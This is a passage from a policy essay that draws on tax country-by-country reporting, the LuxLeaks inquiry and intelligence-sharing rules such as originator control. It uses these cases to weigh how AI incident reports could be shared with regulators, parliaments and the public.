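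The oversight clause would still be worth copying for AI incident reports, but an AI agreement would need to name parliaments, because the tax commentary allows them to be excluded.

### What confidential reports changed

Groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold are similar in size, but only the larger ones file, so researchers can estimate the effect of filing by comparing how the two sets' tax rates changed after 2016. If the rate for groups that file rose from 24% to 25%, for example, while the rate for the others fell from 24% to 23.5%, the estimated effect would be 1.5 percentage points.

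Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting*, used both methods. The effective tax rate, meaning tax as a share of pre-tax profit, rose by 1–2 percentage points among the groups that had to file. Profit shifting fell only from 2018, and Joshi considered this effect limited at that stage. Governments also began exchanging the reports in 2018, which may explain the timing, though the matching dates are weak evidence of a link.

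Hugger (2019) also found a rise of about one point, and a stronger response from companies whose risk of detection had increased most. But the total tax these companies paid did not rise, possibly because they did less business. An unusually large number of companies also reported revenue just below the threshold, presumably to avoid filing. This makes comparisons around the threshold somewhat less reliable, because some companies below it chose to be there.

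A newer study supports Hugger's explanation. Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma (2025), in *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union*, found that the affected groups' sales fell by 5% compared with those of similar groups. In their model, a company that buys materials at an inflated price from its own subsidiary in a tax haven saves tax on every unit. This works like a subsidy, so the company buys more, charges less and sells more. Its sales fall when the risk of an audit ends the practice.

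A higher tax rate can leave a group's tax bill almost unchanged if its profit falls. A group that earns €1 billion and pays 20% owes €200 million. If its rate rises to 21% and its profit falls by 5%, along with its sales, it owes 21% of €950 million, which is €199.5 million. Governments may still collect more tax overall, because smaller competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales and pay tax on the profit. Bajgar and colleagues found that the four largest companies' share of sales fell by two percentage points in industries where leading companies had to report.

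The most recent study of the confidential reports, *Private Country-by-Country Reporting and the Misalignment between Profits and Economic Activity* (Joshi, Markle and Robinson, 2026), found that groups reduced the mismatch between where they reported profits and where they did business. But subsidiaries with a lot of activity and little profit, in countries that are not tax havens, did this by cutting fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. The host country was left with less investment and not necessarily more profit to tax, even though the subsidiaries' figures looked more consistent.

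On balance, confidential reports seem to have made companies somewhat more careful. This differs from Ma's finding that governments' reports on themselves to the ILO did not measurably improve how they treated workers. Companies also write their own tax reports, but the tax authority that reads them can audit the company and send it a bill, as the optimists' theory requires. The public also gained a little. *When Mandatory Private Disclosure Meets Voluntary Public Disclosure* found that companies became more likely to publish forecasts of their after-tax earnings once they had to file the confidential reports. Investors can use those forecasts, but a campaign group can't use them to find out where a company books its profits.

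### What happened when banks had to publish

After the financial crisis, an EU law of 2013 required banks with foreign subsidiaries to publish their revenue, profits, staff numbers and taxes for each country. Because these reports were public rather than confidential, people outside government could analyse them. Campaign groups soon used them to rank the banks. In *Tax Planning by European Banks*, Barake (2022) built a database of 51 banks from 18 countries and found that their profits responded to differences in tax rates, which suggests that they were shifting profits.

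*Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (Overesch and Wolff, 2021) examined banks whose business in tax havens became public for the first time. Their tax expense rose relative to that of purely domestic banks and multinational banks with no tax-haven business to reveal. Overesch and Wolff concluded that public reporting works only when it exposes something. Another study, cited by Soffe and Incerti, found that banks' effective tax rates rose by about 3.6 percentage points. That is more than researchers usually find for confidential reports, but the studies cover different industries and years and use different methods, so the comparison does not prove that publicity caused the larger increase.

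Other results conflict. Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020), in *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting*, found that banks shifted less profit but, in Soffe and Incerti's summary, found little evidence that they avoided less tax overall. Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane (2025) found that banks cut their number of subsidiaries in tax havens by about a third compared with insurers, which did not have to publish country-by-country reports. An earlier study of the largest banks had found no decrease.

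These findings may be compatible. Many of the subsidiaries that banks closed were in tiny havens where they did little business, and closing one makes a published list look better without necessarily changing the tax bill. Developers could respond similarly to AI reporting, by fixing only what they must report publicly.

### LuxLeaks and the documents MEPs could not get

While governments were designing the new reports, journalists exposed tax rulings, which are assurances from a tax authority about how it will treat a company's arrangements. On 5 November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) released some 28,000 pages of confidential documents from Luxembourg. The documents described more than 500 arrangements with over 300 multinationals between 2002 and 2010, according to the European Parliament's *Report on tax rulings and other measures similar in nature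 or effect* (2015). Rulings are legal and can be harmless, but many of the Luxembourg rulings cut companies' taxes drastically.

EU governments already had to exchange tax information relevant to one another, but the Parliament found that practically none of them did. A government that attracts a company with a generous tax ruling has little reason to tell the country losing the tax. Similarly, an AI developer's home state may prefer not to mention an incident that would embarrass an important industry.

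Many MEPs wanted a full committee of inquiry, which would have had the strongest claim to national governments' documents. ICIJ's *Calls for EU LuxLeaks inquiry rejected despite support* (2015) reports that a quarter of MEPs had backed an investigation. Parliament's leaders chose a special committee with weaker powers. The committee invited 18 multinationals to appear, not counting accountancy and tax advice firms, and four agreed.

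The committee also asked for papers from the Code of Conduct Group, in which governments had discussed harmful tax practices in private since 1998. According to a parliamentary question (Lucke, 2015, *TAXE Special Committee*), the tax commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said he needed the member states' consent to release the papers and that some had refused. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament counted 14 governments that had refused to disclose anything.

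In October 2015 the committee's chair negotiated limited access to documents for a few MEPs, including two from each political group (Agence Europe's *Parliament's Taxe committee to have strictly regulated access to documents*, 2015). Less than three weeks later, these MEPs had evidence that the Commission had known since 2009 that governments were not exchanging information on transfer prices, the prices one part of a group charges another (Agence Europe's *Parliament dissatisfied with code of conduct documents*, 2015). This is good evidence for the pessimists, because officials had known for years about a failure that MEPs learned of only after a leak and months of argument.

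Access improved slowly. In January 2016 Fabio De Masi, a German MEP, took the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice over the missing papers, according to Agence Europe's *Fabio De Masi MEP hits out at Commission over document access* (2016). By February governments were willing to let the committee see the group's minutes, but any matter still under discussion had to stay private (Agence Europe, *Commission to give EP access to minutes of Code of Conduct group*, 2016). In July Parliament was still asking for permanent access.

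Competition officials at the Commission had done much better, because they could require governments to answer them. A US Senate subcommittee, which had power over Apple as an American company, helped them just by holding a public hearing in May 2013, where it published evidence about Apple's tax arrangements in Ireland. The next month the Commission began asking several governments about their tax rulings, and it opened a formal case on Apple in June 2014, five months before LuxLeaks. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's order that Ireland recover about €13 billion from the company.

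LuxLeaks led to more exchange between governments. The European Commission proposed in March 2015 that governments share cross-border tax rulings automatically. They adopted the law that December, and the exchanges began in 2017. A French tax inspector can now learn of a Luxembourg ruling that affects France without waiting for a leak. But the rulings remain secret, so the MEPs and journalists who pressed for change still can't read them.

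A confidential exchange can thus strengthen a regulator that has its own powers, while legislators and the press still depend on leaks. Leaks are a poor substitute because they happen by chance and the people who supply them take a serious personal risk. Luxembourg, for example, prosecuted two former employees of the accountancy firm PwC and a journalist over the leaked documents.

### The 2021 directive and companies that expected publicity

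In 2016 the European Commission proposed making large companies' country-by-country reports public. Governments argued about it until 2021, when Portugal, which was chairing their meetings, secured an agreement. The resulting directive requires about 6,000 multinationals active in the EU to publish separate figures for each member state and for places on the EU's lists of problematic tax jurisdictions. They can combine their figures for the rest of the world, so a reader may not be able to tell how much profit a company books in Switzerland, for example, though tax authorities can.

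Most of the first reports are due by the end of 2026, so their effects can't be studied yet. Soffe and Incerti looked at whether companies changed their behaviour in advance. Using data on 2,598 listed European companies from 2019 to 2023, they compared those likely to fall under the directive with smaller ones. Tax authorities had already received the same kind of report for years, so a response to the directive should reflect fear of publicity more than fear of an audit.

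Soffe and Incerti found no effect on average. But effective tax rates rose by 5–8 points among large energy, utility and property companies, which had recently appeared in many news stories about scandals. The rise was concentrated in companies with a published rating of their environmental and social conduct, which Soffe and Incerti treat as a sign that a company cares about its reputation. Large banks, which are exempt from the directive because they already publish under older, less detailed rules, cut their effective tax rates by more than 7 points.

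Soffe and Incerti suggest that campaigners had moved on from the banks. Transparency International's website for tracking banks' taxes, for instance, now leads to a gaming platform. If they are right, a published report does little once people stop reading it. The same could happen in AI if journalists studied every report from OpenAI and Anthropic and ignored the other developers.

These results need more caution than those from the studies of confidential reports. The effects appear only when the companies are divided by industry, and the main analysis leaves out technology and consumer businesses. Other tax changes may also have affected the results. Governments agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax with the same revenue threshold as the reporting rules, and several European countries imposed windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022. The minimum tax can't easily explain the banks' lower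 rates, however, because banks are exempt from the new reporting rules but not from the minimum tax.

### Trade secrets and the risk to cooperation

Companies have long worried that confidential reports would not stay confidential. *Should US multinationals expect their CbC data to remain confidential?*, by the lawyers Mikolaitis and Pieron, discusses this concern among American groups. The concern has some basis. If a company sells one product to a few large customers in a small country, its published profit there could show those customers how far they can push down the price. Under the 2021 directive, member states may therefore let companies delay publishing a figure for up to five years if publication would seriously harm their commercial position. Companies may not delay figures for the listed tax jurisdictions.

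Governments worry instead about losing each other's cooperation. According to the OECD's commentary, tax authorities can help one another only if each trusts the others to keep information secret, and a country may suspend its help if another fails to do so. This is a strong argument against letting a tax authority publish reports it receives from abroad, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to publish their own figures, because no government then breaks a promise to another. The number of links for exchanging confidential reports was still growing in 2025, four years after the EU agreed to public reporting, although the effect on cooperation may become clearer once thousands of companies have published.

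AI regulators could separate the two kinds of report in the same way. A developer would send the regulator a full account of an incident and publish a short form giving the date, the model, the type of harm, and when the developer told those affected. Fixed, compulsory questions would make companies easier to compare than the voluntary Hiroshima reports do. Unlike a tax report, the public form would have to omit details that could help an attacker.

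## Intelligence sharing: when the supplier decides what a parliament may see

Treaties settle who may read the tax reports that governments exchange, but when intelligence services share information, the supplier usually decides who may see it. This is originator control, which intelligence services call the third-party rule and British courts call the control principle.

Suppose intelligence service A tells service B that a man in B's country is planning an attack. The police there search his home and find nothing. The man complains, and B's parliament asks to read A's report. B has a copy but may not hand it over unless A agrees. A may well refuse, and A's own parliament has little reason to ask about a failed search abroad, so the report might never reach either parliament.

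Services have good reasons for wanting the rule, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency lists three in *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. The rule protects sources from exposure by careless disclosure, builds trust between partners, and prevents false confirmation. If B passes A's report to C, and C passes it back to A without saying where it came from, A may think a second source supports its original claim.

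### The Bundestag and the American search terms

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched data from an internet hub using terms supplied by the US National Security Agency (NSA). These "selectors" were details such as phone numbers and email addresses, according to the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016). After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, German media reported that the targets included officials and companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. In March 2014 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry, which asked the government for the lists of selectors to find out whom Germany had helped to spy on.

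The government asked for American consent, did not get it, and refused the request in June 2015. Two opposition groups, the Left and the Greens, took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court and lost.

Much of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) nevertheless favours Parliament. The judges held that a committee's right to see government files comes from the constitution, so a promise to a foreign state cannot limit it directly. They said Parliament and the government share responsibility for the country's secrets, and the government cannot treat Parliament's members as outsiders if both sides have effective safeguards against leaks. They also thought oversight was more necessary when intelligence services cooperate, because cooperation moves some decisions beyond the reach of German democratic institutions.

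The government won because the judges found reasonable its prediction that breaking its promise would harm cooperation with foreign partners. The state has a constitutional duty to protect the population, and the government argued that its services could not do this without those partners. The United States had already taken some steps in response to the dispute and announced further consequences if Germany released the lists. The constitution gives the government wide discretion in foreign affairs, so the judges reviewed the prediction only to a limited extent.

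The supplier also decided whether the committee was a "third party". The Federal Constitutional Court treated it as one because the United States had expressly said it was. The court rejected the argument that the committee fell outside that term because a parliament belongs to the state that received the information and American officials knew the BND was subject to parliamentary oversight.

The information the committee had received counted in the government's favour, although the court did not think it fully met the committee's right to evidence. The government had described the cooperation, the make-up of the lists and the BND's filtering, and had said how many search terms the BND rejected. It had also proposed that an independent expert read the lists, and the committee appointed the expert and wrote the questions. Even the public version of the expert's report gave the types of target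 among the rejected terms, including German embassies, EU institutions, and members of European governments and parliaments.

The judges said the names of the targets were "more a matter of general and political interest" than essential to oversight. This is hard to accept, because a committee that wants to know whether the BND helped a foreign agency spy on a German company needs the company's name, if only to call it as a witness. The reasoning also rewards threats, since the government's case for withholding information grows stronger the more harm a supplier threatens to do if a parliament sees it.

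The outcome is close to what Moravcsik's account of executive power would predict. The expert's report is a partial exception, since it gave legislators information that Germany had only because the NSA had shared it. But the inquiry began with a leak, as did the European Parliament's work on tax rulings.

### Seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

British judges went further than German judges had, in a case about torture. Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, was arrested in Pakistan in 2002 and later held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay. His lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the British government to disclose documents that could help him defend himself against American charges.

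The High Court's judgment of August 2008 left out seven short paragraphs summarising American reports to British services about how interrogators had treated Mohamed, including by depriving him of sleep. The foreign secretary argued that publishing them would break the control principle. The High Court decided in October 2009 to publish them anyway, and all three appeal judges agreed, according to the summary in the Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application)* (2010). The paragraphs appeared on 10 February 2010. Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010) reported that the material helped to support Mohamed's claim that British authorities had facilitated his ill-treatment.

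The ruling was a narrow defeat for the control principle. By the time of the appeal, an American court had made its own disclosures about Mohamed's treatment. The British government said it accepted the ruling in light of these disclosures, and that the judges had upheld the principle itself. Without them, the appeal might have gone the other way. A published judgment in the supplier's country therefore helped a court in the recipient's country in a way that no confidential exchange between the two governments had.

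The UK government then set out to change the law. It argued that allies were losing confidence in Britain and that some had already begun to regulate or restrict intelligence exchanges. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but it is plausible, since the United States had threatened Germany with similar restrictions.

The UK's *Justice and Security Act 2013* closed the route that Mohamed's lawyers had used. Courts have a general power to order disclosure for someone who needs evidence of another party's wrongdoing, but section 17 bars them from using it for "sensitive" information. This covers anything that an intelligence service holds or supplied, and anything derived from such material. Ministers can extend the ban to other information by certifying that disclosure would damage national security or international relations. According to the Act's explanatory notes, a party can challenge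 a certificate in court, but not the automatic ban on intelligence material.

The Act also lets judges in civil cases consider secret evidence in closed hearings. The claimant and their lawyers have to leave, and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests. A judge can then rule on a case that depends on foreign intelligence, but the claimant may never learn why it succeeded or failed.

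Parliament accepted a similar limit on itself. The Act gave its Intelligence and Security Committee a firmer legal basis. But a minister may withhold information from the committee if the foreign government that supplied it does not consent to disclosure and the minister considers that national security requires withholding it. A minister who fears losing an ally's cooperation could probably meet both conditions.

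### Treating overseers as part of the recipient

Another solution is to stop treating the overseer as a third party. If service A's report may go to everyone at service B who needs it, B's official watchdog can count as one of them. The Fundamental Rights Agency reported that Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden took this view of their oversight bodies. But it found that oversight bodies in other countries were often considered third parties and so could not assess information from abroad. It recommended that governments exempt them from this restriction.

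A second ruling required Germany to move in this direction. Journalists and others had challenged a 2016 law on foreign surveillance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that the third-party rule must not obstruct legal oversight of the BND. The judges called the rule a flexible administrative practice with no legal force of its own. Germany remained bound by its existing promises, but in future it had to design its oversight bodies, and change its agreements with foreign services, so that those bodies no longer counted as third parties.

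Parliament gained much less from this than the new overseers did. The Federal Constitutional Court required them to be independent, sworn to strict secrecy and separate from Parliament, because it saw practical limits to how well politicians can keep secrets. The overseers must brief the Bundestag's oversight body confidentially and must be able to report criticism to Parliament and the public in general terms. A member of Parliament could therefore learn that the BND had mishandled American material, but perhaps not what the material was.

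Specialist bodies have generally done better than elected politicians:

| Body | Access to intelligence from abroad |
|---|---|
| Bundestag's NSA inquiry | Summaries and an expert's report, but not the lists |
| Germany's new legal overseers | The third-party rule must not block them |
| Oversight bodies in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden | Not treated as third parties |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Unlimited, according to the German judges |
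| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | A minister may refuse if the supplier objects and national security requires it |

Some evidence suggests that this approach is workable. The German judges pointed to Britain, whose overseers had full access while its services continued to cooperate closely with allies. Exchanges involving the Belgian and Dutch services also increased during the 2010s. Nobody can tell what partners held back, but the possibility that an overseer would see their intelligence clearly did not stop them from sharing it.

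It is harder to show that access made the services behave better. Belgium's oversight committee criticised the lack of clear rules on when its services could cooperate with foreign ones, and the country's National Security Council adopted a directive on the subject in 2016. But the criticism concerned Belgian guidelines, which the committee could have read without an exemption from the third-party rule.

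In Germany, the Independent Control Council, a new federal authority, began its oversight work in January 2022 (Wetzling, *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, 2024). When the federal data protection commissioner later objected that the BND had denied her access to information, the Chancellery replied that the council's oversight took precedence. She sued, and on 4 March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case as inadmissible (*BVerwG-Urteil erschwert datenschutzrechtliche Kontrolle des BND durch BfDI*, 2026). The judges held that she had no right to enforce her powers in court. They did not decide which body should take precedence, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*.

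A government draft of July 2026 would concentrate more intelligence oversight in the council. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that it had ten days to comment on 707 pages. One well-informed overseer may be better than several that the BND can turn away. But if that overseer becomes too close to the service, as NISA did to Japan's nuclear operators, nobody else will have the documents needed to notice.

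### Overseers who could not compare notes

Even an overseer with full access sees only one side of an exchange. The supplier's overseer can check whether the supplier collected the information lawfully, and the recipient's overseer can check how the recipient used it. To judge the whole exchange, the two overseers would need to talk to each other.

In a project that began in 2015, oversight bodies from Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters, and met regularly to compare methods and findings. *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), a joint statement issued through the Dutch body, CTIVD, reports that none of the five had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with the others and that they shared no classified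 information. They often could not discuss things that all five already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services. Some information that was public in one country was confidential in another.

The five bodies warned of an "oversight gap" and proposed two modest changes. The first was that overseers should at least be able to discuss the agreements between the services they oversee. The second was that they should then be able to share any information the services had already shared with each other. Secrecy is a weak objection to the second proposal, since both governments already have the information. It would still need the services' cooperation or a change in the law, and the overseers did not ask to set aside national secrecy rules.

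Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner welcomed the statement, and cooperation has since widened. The Intelligence Oversight Working Group (2025) has nine member bodies from eight countries, now including Britain, Canada and Sweden. Its charter provides for one meeting of chairs and two staff meetings a year, as well as joint projects. But the charter is not legally binding, and under its terms, what members share may depend on agreements between the services they oversee. The services can therefore still limit what their oversight bodies tell each other.

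The Five Eyes countries have a similar council of non-political oversight bodies. Its charter, published by the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), mentions exploring where members may share the results of reviews. The council's 2025 meeting included classified sessions (FIORC, 2025), so its members can discuss more than the five European bodies could in 2018. Neither charter describes a case in which two members examined both ends of the same exchange. For now, the best-supported benefit is that overseers learn methods from one another, much as the AI institutes do through the Network.

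### How far the rule reaches AI

AI institutes may not have copied the third-party rule. The short public statements on the US–China incident channel do not include such a term. AISI is willing to name models it has tested itself, but this does not show how it would treat another government's results. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses is a similar restriction, but it binds companies, not governments.

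The case for secrecy is also weaker in AI. Disclosing an intelligence report may put an informant's life at risk, whereas a government can usually remove the sensitive details from an AI incident report and still tell a parliament what happened. But the worry about false confirmation applies almost unchanged. If three institutes repeat one developer's test result without saying where it came from, a regulator may think three teams have tested the model.

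Originator control is most likely to affect AI oversight where intelligence agencies handle the information. Some already do. Australia's signals agency helped deal with the Medicare breach, and the US director of national intelligence leads the task force that wants developers to report incidents.

Under British law, the protection given to a foreign warning could depend on which office receives it. Suppose the US government warns Britain that a new model can break into hospital systems. If the warning goes to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and AISI uses it in an assessment, section 17 automatically covers the parts of the assessment that derive from it. If the warning goes straight to AISI, which is not an intelligence service, a minister would normally have to issue a certificate for section 17 to apply, and a party to the case could challenge that certificate.

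Access also depends on who sends the information. The foreign consent rule that applies to Parliament's intelligence committee covers information from foreign governments and their agencies. It does not cover a warning that OpenAI sends to Britain directly, although ministers might find other grounds for withholding one. A host state's parliament may therefore be better off if developers must notify the host state directly instead of leaving that to their home government.

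The German judges called the third-party rule flexible, which suggests that governments could agree to let parliaments read the AI incident reports they exchange. The best time to agree is before the first report arrives. Germany asked for American consent only after its services had come to depend on the intelligence exchange, so it could not risk losing the exchange by ignoring the refusal.
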